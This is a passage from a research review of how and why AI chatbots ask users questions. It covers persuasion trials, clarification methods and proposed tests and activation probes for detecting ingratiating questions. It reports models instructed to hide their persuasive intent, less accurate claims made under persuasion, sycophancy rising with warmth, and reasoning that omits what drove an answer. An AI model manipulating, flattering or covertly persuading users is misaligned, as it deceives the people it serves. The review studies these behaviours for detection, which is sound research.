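Questions might still make the person who answers them more receptive. *Receptiveness to Opposing Views* (Minson and Chen, 2022) argues that receptiveness develops during a conversation and depends heavily on how the other person behaves. But receptive people don't necessarily change their minds. According to Civic Science Fellows, a vaccine study by Minson found that phrases such as "I understand this is important to you" increased trust and willingness to engage, though the researchers were never able to show that such language persuaded more people.

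*Listen for a change?*, a field experiment, is the best test of this gap between trust and agreement. Trained canvassers talked by video for about ten minutes with each of 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement to the person's opinions. They measured people's views straight afterwards and again five weeks later.

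The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and these effects lasted. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about the conversation, but the story was just as persuasive without it.

This is strong evidence against the idea that questions win agreement by creating goodwill, at least in short conversations about divisive subjects. People evidently noticed the listening, since their opinions of the canvassers improved, but this didn't make them agree more. The experiment didn't separate questions from the rest of good listening, but it would be odd if questions alone increased agreement when good listening as a whole did not.

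People may be easier to influence when they have no settled opinion. Zheng and colleagues studied everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock, a product few people have firm opinions about. Participants accepted more faulty recommendations after an assistant had asked about their preferences. However, the assistant also used their answers, so they may have accepted its advice out of goodwill, because it was tailored to them, or because they reasonably believed that advice based on their own preferences needed less checking.

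### Models that draw out people's views

In deep canvassing, campaigners draw out a person's views before arguing for their own. This combines the two routes, because the conversation may build rapport and the answers may show which arguments to use. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested it with models as one of eight strategies.

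Their three studies involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model trying to persuade them of it, and rated it again. The researchers randomly chose the model's instructions. In the simplest version, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. In others, they told it to provide facts and evidence, tell stories, point out that similar people agreed, appeal to the person's moral values or use rhetoric drawn from parliamentary debates. In the deep-canvassing version, they told it to draw out and listen to the person's views first. In the last version, they described all these strategies and let the model choose.

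Models instructed to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models given the plain instruction. Models instructed to use deep canvassing, which meant finding out what people thought before arguing with them, were significantly less persuasive than those given the plain instruction.

The likely reason is that asking questions leaves less room for factual claims, since conversations were limited to ten exchanges. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. If that relationship is causal, a model that asks about someone's views instead of making three claims loses 0.9 points, so the question makes it more persuasive only if the answer improves its remaining arguments by more than that. The claims don't have to be true to persuade. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use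 information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

This experiment didn't isolate the effect of asking questions. The deep-canvassing instruction changed the order and content of the arguments as well as how many questions the model asked, and models given other instructions could ask questions too.

Skilled people don't seem to gain much from asking either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders, from crowdworkers to world-champion debaters. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and the category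 combines questions and listening with two other methods, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of questions.

The models, which had instructions to provide information, shifted opinions by about 14 points, compared with just under 10 for debaters who had practised against the AI. When the researchers limited the models to messages of human length and speed, the models only tied with these debaters. The models' checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, and of how well the other party understood them by about 7. The loss of goodwill could explain some of the drop in persuasion, but probably not much, because the researchers could detect no remaining difference between the models and the human persuaders once they took the number of claims into account.

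### Persuading people to act

Getting people to act may require different methods from changing their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, and told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. In the second of two experiments, talking with one of these models made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than talking about something unrelated did.

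That experiment compared eight strategies. None was based on rapport or listening, but two depended on getting the user to say certain things. In "commitment escalation", the model led the user from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge. In "implementation intentions", it helped the user plan when, where and how to act.

| Strategy | Increase in petition signing, in percentage points |
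|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

A model could easily pursue either of these two strategies through questions such as "Could you sign it this evening?" Such a question would work because a user who says yes finds it awkward to back out. It need not create goodwill or give the model information to use in tailoring. There is little evidence that such questions are especially effective, though, because all eight strategies worked, the differences between them were small, and the researchers did not count questions.

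The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign, and across strategies the two effects were not reliably correlated. We therefore can't infer from deep canvassing's poor performance in the earlier experiments whether it would get people to act.

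Goodwill may matter more when the request is for money. In another experiment in the contest with human persuaders, professional fundraisers and a model each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7. People also found the model more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. However, the model had instructions to explain what donations achieve, and people who feel persuaded may rate everything about a conversation more highly, so the ratings don't show that warmth made people give more.

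### What an answer is worth to a persuader

Questions can produce the useful knowledge that the tailoring route requires. In *How do we get to know someone?*, Brockbank had 188 people answer questions that ranged from small talk to deeper ones, then used a language model to predict their personalities. The predictions were more accurate with the answers than without them, and answers to deeper questions helped more than answers to small talk.

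However, knowing more about someone adds little to political persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models personal information in advance. The simplest version gave the model the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. More elaborate versions trained the models on such information and nine other details, including age, education and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, less than a twentieth of the typical 9.4-point shift. No version added as much as a full point.

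The answer to a question helps a persuader only if different people need different arguments. The rail example assumed a large difference, with each argument persuading 30% of the people it suited and 10% of the rest. If the figures were 21% and 19%, asking would raise sales only from 20% to 21%, about the same proportional gain as personalisation brought. In politics, the same facts seem to work on nearly everyone, so a persuader has little reason to ask people about themselves in order to choose an argument.

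These figures probably understate the value of answers, because the experiment measured only what a model gains from knowing things beforehand. Even without personal information, a model could read what people wrote during the conversation and respond to their objections. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Responding to what people said may account for some of that difference, but conversations also contain more facts than a short message.

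Tailoring might be much more powerful in selling than in political persuasion, because a seller can change the offer as well as the argument. For example, a lender that learns a borrower is desperate can change the terms of the loan. The models in the political experiments had to defend a fixed position, so they could change only their arguments.

### A month with a friendlier model

Goodwill may take longer than ten minutes to build. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied it over four weeks. They altered the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The coldest was formal and distant. The warmest joked, expressed emotions and concern for users, claimed to have had experiences of its own, and gradually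 told users more about itself.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed personal and emotional subjects, and the other half debated government policy. Half of the participants also had a model that remembered their earlier conversations. For comparison, another 1,506 people used a model only once.

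On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the friendlier versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones, but no more helpful. People most liked the version halfway between the unaltered model and the warmest one. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already slightly more than halfway to that level of warmth.

In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points, because people had come to find the friendlier versions less engaging and the colder ones more engaging. Developers who rely on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much regular users want a friendly model.

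People who used the friendlier versions, however, showed more attachment than those who used the colder ones. They were sadder when each week's conversations ended, a difference that grew over the month, and they reported more interest in seeking AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, their sense that the model understood them declined, and their emotional and social health was no better than that of the other group.

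Reliance, the measure closest to influence, combined people's wish to discuss problems with the model between sessions and their use of its information or advice. Friendliness increased it by only 2.7 points. In the policy debates, the models argued for a proposal, and the researchers recorded people's support before and after. Those measurements could have shown whether a friendly model changes more minds, but the main results concern appeal, attachment and wellbeing.

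Friendliness can also make a model less persuasive by making it defer to the user. On tests of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though both settings were more extreme than the ones participants used. A model that agrees with everything the user believes may be well liked, but it will not persuade the user of anything new. It could still strengthen false beliefs the user already holds.

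The friendlier versions may have shown interest partly by asking questions, but the researchers did not vary questions separately, so any of the jokes, confessions or expressions of concern could have produced the results instead.

### Telling a machine about oneself

People need less goodwill toward a model to disclose things to it than to agree with it. In the month-long trial, people's comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the model, well above every other measure of attachment. The model's friendliness raised it by only 2.5 points. Being in the group that discussed personal subjects raised it by 6.7 points, and this gap more than doubled over the four weeks. Bringing up personal subjects may therefore be a better way for a model to get personal information than being charming.

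In *A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025), a robot asked 60 participants the same nine questions but varied how it listened. The questions became steadily more personal, from "Would you like to be famous?" to their most terrible memory and whose death in the family would disturb them most. For a third of the participants, the robot only asked the questions. For another third, it also made sounds such as "oh wow!" or "oh no…" while they spoke. For the rest, it made these sounds and then responded to each answer by reflecting back what they had said. The model that wrote these responses had instructions not to ask questions.

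Participants said far more to a robot that reacted. The median number of utterances was 249 with the robot that only asked questions, about 500 with the one that made sounds, and about 626 with the one that also reflected answers back. The evidence that people revealed more intimate things is much weaker. The three groups did not differ significantly in how deeply they disclosed, although a test for a steady rise across the groups was barely significant for information and feelings. Participants did not feel closer to the robot that reflected their answers, or trust it more, than the other two.

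Tran and colleagues also found that people can mistake listening for curiosity. Participants thought a robot that reflected their answers back had tried harder to get to know them than one that responded only with sounds. One participant praised the reflecting robot's "insightful questions", although every robot had asked the same nine. A warm statement may give much the same impression as a friendly question, so removing friendly questions from a model would not necessarily make it seem less interested in the user.

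The questions themselves were apparently much of the reason people opened up. Even the robot that showed no reaction got people to talk about painful memories. The robot had no use for the answers, but a company could store such answers, or a swindler could exploit them. This can harm users even if they don't like the asker, trust it or change their mind about anything.

### A trial that varied only the questions

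None of these experiments changed only whether a model asks a question. Zheng and colleagues came close, but their assistant tailored its advice to the people it questioned and to no one else. A better trial would vary asking and tailoring separately.

All participants would first complete a short survey covering anything the chatbot might ask about. The chatbot would then either ask about those topics or make an equally friendly remark. Separately, the researchers would decide at random whether its arguments took the survey answers into account.

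| | Same argument for everyone | Argument fitted to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly remark | Neither | Tailoring alone |
| Question | Asking alone | Asking and tailoring |

If questions work through goodwill, the bottom row should do better than the top row even when the argument is the same for everyone. If they work because the asker uses the answers, the right-hand column should do better whether or not the chatbot asks. The friendly remark controls for warmth.

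The four versions would also need the same number of factual claims, since a question that replaced three claims could appear to reduce persuasion only because those claims were missing. The chatbot should acknowledge each answer warmly, even when it doesn't use the answer, because people might otherwise react badly to being ignored, as they did to the self-centred askers whom Yeomans and Wood Brooks studied.

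The effects could be small, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 15 after adjusting for people's starting views. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, researchers would need about 900 people in each group being compared. To detect a difference of 0.43 points, the gain from personalisation in the political experiments, they would need about 19,000 per group. Both comparisons can use the same people, so the total would be about 38,000, roughly half the number who took part in those experiments.

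The researchers would also have to measure trust, disclosure, opinions and actions separately, and measure them again later. In the contest with human persuaders, the models' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. A trial that measured only agreement would also miss the harm in the rail example, where the question worked and the traveller overpaid. To detect that harm, the researchers would have to make the chatbot recommend some options that were bad for the participant, and check whether asking a question first made people more likely to accept them.

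## Behavioural tests of whether the model needs and uses the answer

A model's behaviour alone can reveal a good deal about why it asks questions, which a trial of how the questions affect people can't show. Researchers can estimate whether the model needed the answer, check whether the answer changes its next reply, and see whether it still asks when there is less goodwill to gain.

### Estimating the need for an answer

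To estimate what an answer is worth before the user has given one, a researcher has to predict what the user might say. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues automated this prediction in an agent called REVOIR. Suppose a user tells a household assistant "Make me a coffee." REVOIR has a language model propose several things the user might want and rate how well each fits the conversation. Say it proposes five equally plausible coffees: two with cow's milk, two with oat milk and one black. If only the right coffee is any use, making one without asking satisfies the user with probability 0.4.

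REVOIR then drafts several questions. For each question, it picks one of the possible intentions, has a language model answer as a user with that intention would, and revises its ratings based on the answer. It then drafts a new reply or action and scores it against the intentions that still fit. It averages these scores over the simulated answers to get the expected score after asking the question.

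| Question | What the answer leaves open | Expected score after the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cow's milk, oat milk or black?" | Nothing | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "Do you take milk?" | Which milk, if the user says yes | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Did you sleep well?" | Everything | 0.4 | 0 |

Finally, REVOIR subtracts a penalty for the words the user must read and write, and asks a clarifying question only if the resulting score is higher than the score for acting at once. If the user can correct mistakes, it simulates those corrections too.

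Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked did about 6 points worse than REVOIR. On ambiguous factual questions, methods that tried to reduce uncertainty about the user were almost as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

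Ordinary models don't seem to make this calculation unprompted. When GPT-5.4-mini was given more room to reason, it asked very few questions and its accuracy improved little. It apparently used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

REVOIR is designed to choose questions, but researchers could use the same calculation to audit questions a chatbot has already asked. The audit would be limited by the language models that supply the intentions, answers and scores. If none of the generated intentions involves iced coffee, "Hot or iced?" will score zero and appear pointless. The benchmark's own simulated user agreed with human annotators about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and the benchmark's scoring of answers matched theirs in 41 of 57. REVOIR's versions of both are rougher because it has no access to the user's actual intention.

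Disagreement between models can also reveal that a request is incomplete. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, had five language models answer the same request, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the entropy

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. The entropy is zero if all five agree and rises as their answers diverge. For each request that seemed incomplete, the researchers generated three possible questions and simulated a user's answer to each. The five models then answered the request again with this new information, and the researchers kept the question that reduced the entropy most. "Are you looking forward to the trip?" should do badly here, because knowing the answer won't make five models agree on a departure time.

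The researchers used the selected questions to train a smaller model. Without the selection step, the trained model's questions addressed the right missing detail in 43% of cases instead of 55%, although it judged whether to ask almost as well. Comparing answers before and after a simulated reply therefore helps identify which question is worth asking.

Disagreement between models is a less reliable measure of whether any question is needed, because models also disagree when some of them are wrong. CLAIM flags a request as possibly ambiguous at an entropy of 0.45. With natural logarithms, one dissenting answer among five gives an entropy of 0.50, so a single mistaken model can make a clear request look ambiguous. To limit such errors, Yang and colleagues use another model to judge whether the request is complete, and a further one to decide when the two signals conflict.

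It takes less work to have a model judge the question directly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) uses a judge that reads the conversation up to the question and gives a high rating only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the model being tested can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. A shopping assistant gets a high rating for asking a customer's unstated size, but not for asking a price it can look up on the product page.

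The same study tested eight models as customer-service agents and limited them to between one and three questions per task. They still earned 86% to 94% as much reward as they had with unlimited questions. This means many of the questions they gave up had contributed little. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking.

The study also tested a version of the agents that asked a question only when its estimated information gain about the user's needs exceeded a threshold. The threshold lowered the average reward from 49.4 to 47.4 out of 100 and did not reduce the burden on users. An audit that relied on similar estimates could easily misclassify questions.

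### Ambiguity for a particular model

Whether a model needs the answer to a clarifying question also depends on what the model knows. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both casts can ask "Which film?" and use the reply to choose between them. A model that knows only the 2016 cast has just one correct answer to offer, whichever film the user means, so the reply would not help it choose.

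This argument does not cover a model that knows there is a 1967 film but not who was in it. Asking which film the user means could keep the model from giving the wrong name to someone who means the older one, but so could replying "In the 2016 film, it was Scarlett Johansson." Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out meanings that a model can recognise but not answer.

The CircleClar method first prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model then rewrites the question so that only that answer would be correct, for instance by adding "in the 1967 film". The model answers each rewritten question several times, and CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. If no answers remain, the model should say that it doesn't know. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several remain, it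 should ask a clarifying question.

CircleClar identified the available answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and it was the best method overall for deciding between answering, asking and declining. Most existing methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than chance at predicting whether a particular model had more than one answer available. CircleClar can still give the wrong result when a model returns to the same wrong answer every time.

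An audit of a chatbot's questions should use replies from that chatbot, because a panel of five other models, like CLAIM's, may disagree about a film that the chatbot does not know. Larger models also knew more of the possible answers in these tests, so a model may have more reason to ask as it learns more.

### Questions that lead to better questions

An answer can be useless by itself and still worth having because of what the model can ask next. Suppose a user's washing machine has stopped, and there are four equally likely faults. Advising the right repair scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and telling the user to call an engineer scores 0.6. Without more information, the model should recommend the engineer.

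The answer to "Does it fill with water?" would rule out two of the faults. A guess between the other two would be right only half the time, so the model should still recommend the engineer, and the answer is worth nothing on its own. The same is true of "Does the drum turn?" if that also halves the possibilities. But if the two answers together identify the fault, the model can advise the right repair and score 1, so the pair is worth 0.4, less the trouble of answering two questions.

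REVOIR would ask neither question, because it treats the next answer as the last one before it acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues recognise this as a limitation. The training method of M R and colleagues avoids it by rewarding the result of the whole conversation. The gains from successive questions add up to the total gain, so a question that helps only in combination with a later one is still rewarded.

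An auditor who looks only one question ahead would wrongly dismiss the opening questions of a good diagnosis, which can be useful because of the questions they lead to. But almost any question could eventually lead to a useful one, including "Are you looking forward to the trip?" Anyone who defends a question on these grounds should therefore be able to name the follow-up and show that the model usually asks it.

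### The answer-swap test

The answer-swap test checks whether a model uses the answer to its question, while estimates of need only cover what it could do with one. Researchers stop a conversation just after the model's question and write two answers that real users might give, such as "Illinois" and "Massachusetts". They add each answer to a separate copy of the conversation. A judge who can't see the answers then decides whether the model's next replies differ in substance, for example in the departure time.

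Two replies may differ even when the answer is the same, because models choose their words partly at random. The researchers therefore also give the model the same answer twice and subtract the difference that this produces:

$$\text{Use}(q) = \Pr(\text{replies differ} \mid \text{different answers}) - \Pr(\text{replies differ} \mid \text{same answer}).$$

The results might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

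| Question | Replies differ after different answers | Replies differ after the same answer | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which Springfield?" | 70% | 12% | 58 points |
| "Are you looking forward to the trip?" | 15% | 12% | 3 points |

Even a needed question may fall short of 100%, since trains to two different towns sometimes leave at the same time. With 200 pairs of replies in each condition, the margin of error on the 3-point effect would be about 7 points, so the true effect might well be zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 2,000 pairs in each condition. Collecting enough questions may be hard too. In the tests by Su and Cardie, 80% to 95% of responses answered directly. If a model asks a question in response to about 2% of requests, researchers would need about 10,000 requests to collect 200 questions.

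Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use paired inputs in a similar way. They add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers, and check whether the model's choice changes. One set of cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers about 35% of the time, and another set about 16%. These cues weren't replies to the model's own questions, so the study offers a method but no evidence about clarifying questions. It also shows that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, which is why researchers should compare replies and not just read the model's explanation.

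The result of an answer-swap test depends heavily on which answers researchers choose. If a user says the trip is for a funeral, a good model will offer condolences and may mention flexible tickets. A test that compared only this answer with "Yes, I can't wait" would make the friendly question seem useful. Researchers should sample answers about as often as real users give them, and score changes in tone separately from changes in the help.

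Questions that confirm a guess raise the opposite problem. If a model asks "Springfield, Illinois?" and the user says "Yes" or "That's right", the next reply should be the same. Only "No, Massachusetts" would change it. Madge and colleagues point out that some of the human builders' questions in their study amounted to saying that they had finished and were ready for the next instruction or a correction. The answer to such a question matters only when it corrects something. Researchers should therefore report how much a "no" changes the reply and how often users say no.

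A model can also repeat an answer without using it. It might begin "Since you're going to Illinois" and then give the departure time it would have given anyway, so the judge should ignore such openings. Users are poor substitutes for the judge, because a reply that visibly follows their answer can apparently look right to them even when it fails the request. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted faulty recommendations more readily after answering questions, and those recommendations still followed the preferences people had just expressed.

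A large effect doesn't prove that the question served the user either, since a company's chatbot may use an answer to sell the user something.

### Whether models use the answers they receive

The closest evidence comes from experiments that withhold answers instead of swapping them. M R and colleagues measured how many hidden details of an image a model recovered with and without asking questions. Before training, it recovered 14.8% without asking and 27.7% after asking one question for each hidden detail. After training, the figures were 13.6% and 78.2%. The trained model was no better at guessing, so nearly all the improvement came from asking questions and using the answers. The experiment doesn't show which answers it used.

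Programming allows a stricter test of whether answers help, because researchers can run the finished code. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from reports of real software bugs. One model asked questions about each shortened report, a simulated user answered them from the full version, and a separate coding agent then tried to fix the bug. The researchers also trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about useful details that users can supply.

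| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The coding agent used some of the answers, since it fixed more bugs with them. But as the number of questions grew, its success levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of them. CLARITI did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. About a quarter of CLARITI's questions were about error messages and other signs of what had gone wrong, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's. Of the kinds of detail that could be missing, this one was most closely associated with success.

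Only 37% of GPT-5's questions asked for information that was in the full report but missing from the shortened one. The others asked for details that the shortened report already contained or that the simulated user didn't have. For example, GPT-5 asked one simulated user to distinguish explicit spaces from "TeX glue", a typesetting detail that few people reporting a bug would know. Real users may know things they left out of their reports, so the true share of useful questions could be higher.

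Unanswerable questions may even do harm. A version of CLARITI trained without a reward for asking questions that users could answer asked 2.5 questions per report, but the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than with no questions at all. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that the useless exchanges cluttered the agent's information.

Most of these questions were about software versions, error messages and how to reproduce a fault, which are unlikely subjects for flattery. If well over half of GPT-5's questions here failed to ask for missing information that was available, then idle questions are common even where ingratiation is an unlikely explanation. Finding that a chatbot's friendly questions are idle would therefore be only weak evidence that they are ingratiating.

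A model may also need an answer and then fail to use it. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small models on conversations about companies' finances. The models almost never asked about ambiguous requests before training, but did so about 70% of the time afterwards. After correctly deciding to ask, Llama 3 gave the right final answer in only 28% of cases and Qwen2.5 in only 18%. Some failures occurred because the model had asked about the wrong detail, so the failure rates overstate how often it misused a helpful answer.

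In an answer-swap test, such a model might give the same wrong figure whichever year the user named, so its question would seem to serve no purpose. Researchers could check whether the model is able to use the year by including it in the original request. If the model still gives the wrong figure, it can't use the information in any form. If it gives the right one, it can use the information but doesn't do so when the user supplies it in reply to a question. That could be a weakness in handling longer conversations, or a sign that the model asked for some other reason.

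### Changing what the model gains by asking

A question that fails both earlier tests may be ingratiating, but it may also be a habit or a mistake. To find out whether it is ingratiating, researchers need to vary how much goodwill the question can win while keeping the need for the answer the same.

Researchers could tell the model that a request for a train time comes from a program that runs a station display and can answer questions about the journey. The model would still need to ask "Which Springfield?", but asking "Are you looking forward to the trip?" couldn't please anyone. Suppose the friendly question appears in 30% of replies to people and 8% of replies to the program, while the needed question falls from 60% to 55%. The friendly question falls by 22 points and the needed one by 5, so a general reluctance to question programs doesn't explain the other 17 points.

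Another way is to keep the user human but vary what the user likes. One user might mention finding small talk with machines tiresome, and another might mention enjoying it. Neither should tell the model what to do, because a model that stopped asking questions when told to would only be following instructions.

Researchers can also reverse the design by removing the need for an answer while keeping the goodwill a question could earn. The user might write "When does the train to Springfield, Illinois, leave? I can't wait to go." A model that asked "Which Springfield?" only because it needed the answer should now stop. The message also answers "Are you looking forward to the trip?" If the model asks "What are you most excited about?" instead, and finds a similar replacement whenever the user answers a friendly question in advance, it can't be asking to get any particular answer.

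These designs can't fully separate an attempt to please from other explanations. People rarely make small talk with display boards, so a model that imitates human writing might drop the friendly question too. A considerate model would stop asking a user who dislikes small talk. Questions that help people think would also disappear when a program replaces the user, because a program has no decision to think through. A sharper test would keep the user the same and change only whether the model expects that user to rate the conversation. If friendly questions became more common when the model expected a rating, concern for the user's comfort could not explain the increase.

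A model may still be ingratiating if it asks friendly questions equally often in every version of the test. It may ask them everywhere, even when its output goes to a display board, because it learned that raters liked them or because it copied them from human text. To distinguish these two causes, researchers would have to compare the model before and after preference training.

### Charging for questions

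Penalising each question seems to be a simpler test. A model that asks only to get information should stop when the penalty exceeds the value of the answer. If it keeps asking, critics might conclude that it has another reason to ask, such as gaining the user's goodwill.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows why this conclusion would be unsafe. Seven models answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could consult an expert about each one. A correct answer earned one point. Consulting the expert deducted up to 1.5 points for waiting time, and sometimes more as a separate charge. At the highest deduction, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5 even if the expert's answer was correct, while a model that answered wrongly on its own scored 0. The models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of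 cases.

When the penalty for waiting, which was meant to discourage consultation, rose from nothing to 0.1 points, four of the models consulted the expert 12 to 14 percentage points more often. Merely saying that the expert would reply after zero seconds, with no penalty, increased consultation in five models by as much as 23 percentage points. A fair comparison should therefore mention a penalty in both conditions and set it to zero in one.

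Part of the problem was that the models were bad at weighing costs against benefits. They almost always identified the larger of two numbers, but when they had to work out from the stated accuracies and costs whether consulting was worthwhile, they chose correctly only 58.5% to 69% of the time. When they were given the expected score of each option, this rose to between 83% and nearly 100%. All seven models consulted more often when they were less confident, so their choices did reflect their need for help, but they responded badly to the cost of consulting.

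In this experiment, the models asked an expert for answers to test questions and had no user to please. If a chatbot kept asking users friendly questions despite a penalty for asking, that would also be poor evidence that it wanted to please them.

Training can make models respond to penalties. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a diagnostic agent with a penalty of 10 for ordering a complete blood count, while other tests had penalties between 0 and 1. The agent ordered the blood count in 2.5% of cases, while an agent trained with ordinary penalties ordered it in 19.2%. Its diagnoses also became slightly less accurate. You et al. found that training reduced the points their models lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%. Before using a penalty to study friendly questions, researchers should therefore check that the model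 stops making useless requests in a neutral task when the penalty for them is high.

### Combining the tests

A result on one test can have several causes, so the pattern across all the tests is more informative. The table omits questions meant to help users think, which can look idle or ingratiating on every test.

| Did the model need the answer? | Does the answer change its reply? | Does it ask less when there is less goodwill to gain? | Explanation favoured |
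|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A genuine request for information |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A question that both informs and pleases |
| Yes | No, even if the original request includes it | No | The model can't use the information |
| Yes | No, but the model uses the same information if the original request includes it | Yes | Ingratiation through a question that looks necessary |
| Rarely | Only when the user says no | No | A check that the model has understood |
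| Only together with a later answer | Mainly by changing the next question | No | A step towards a more useful question |
| No | Only in tone or repeated words | Yes | Ingratiation |
| No | No | No | Habit, a misjudged need, or a question that the model learned because raters liked it |

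## What a model's internal states could show about why it asks

Two models might ask "Are you looking forward to the trip?" after giving a train time, equally often and in the same conversations, but for different reasons. One model's asking might depend on internal signs that the user will like the question, while the other might add the question to any reply about travel. Behavioural tests can miss this difference, but researchers who can read and alter a model's internal states can also look for it there.

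No published study appears to have used these methods to look for ingratiation in a model's questions. The closest work, on flattery, ambiguous requests and confidence, suggests how researchers could run such a study and what could mislead them.

### How probes and steering work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These numbers, called activations, hold what the model has extracted from the text, and later layers use them to produce the next token.

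A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property from the activations. To build one for incomplete requests, researchers run the model on many requests that lack a necessary detail and many that don't, and record the activations $h$ at one layer. The simplest method subtracts one group's average from the other's:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{incomplete}} - \bar{h}_{\text{complete}}.$$

The result is a direction $w$ in the space of activations. To score a new request, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in $w$ and add the products, which gives $h \cdot w$. Suppose each request had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for incomplete requests and (1, 1) for complete ones. Then $w$ is (2, 0), and the point halfway between the averages scores 4. A new request with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is above 4, so the probe classifies it as incomplete.

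A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may make no use of it. Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha w.$$

With $\alpha = -0.5$, the activations in the example become (1.5, 4), and their score of 3 is on the complete side. If the model then stops asking "Which Springfield?", this direction can affect whether it asks. Kirk and colleagues used steering to make a model friendlier in their month-long trial.

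Adding a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction, because a large addition can create activations that never arise in ordinary use. Removing the direction is a better check. In the example, researchers would set the first number to the same value for every request, so that later layers couldn't use it to tell complete requests from incomplete ones. If the model still asked questions as often and as appropriately as before, it must have been relying on something else.

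### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used these methods to test whether two kinds of sycophancy have a common source. They gave models arithmetic problems and simple factual questions, along with a user's claim about the answer. Agreeing with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with one who says it is 6 is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are fantastic", whether or not the claim is right. The researchers used only problems that the model could solve under a neutral prompt, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

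Researchers found a direction for each behaviour by subtracting average activations. In the early layers of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, and the activations mostly distinguished agreement from disagreement. By the middle layers, a reply showing one kind of agreement had a more than 97% chance of scoring higher on that kind's direction than a reply without it. Praise had a separate direction throughout.

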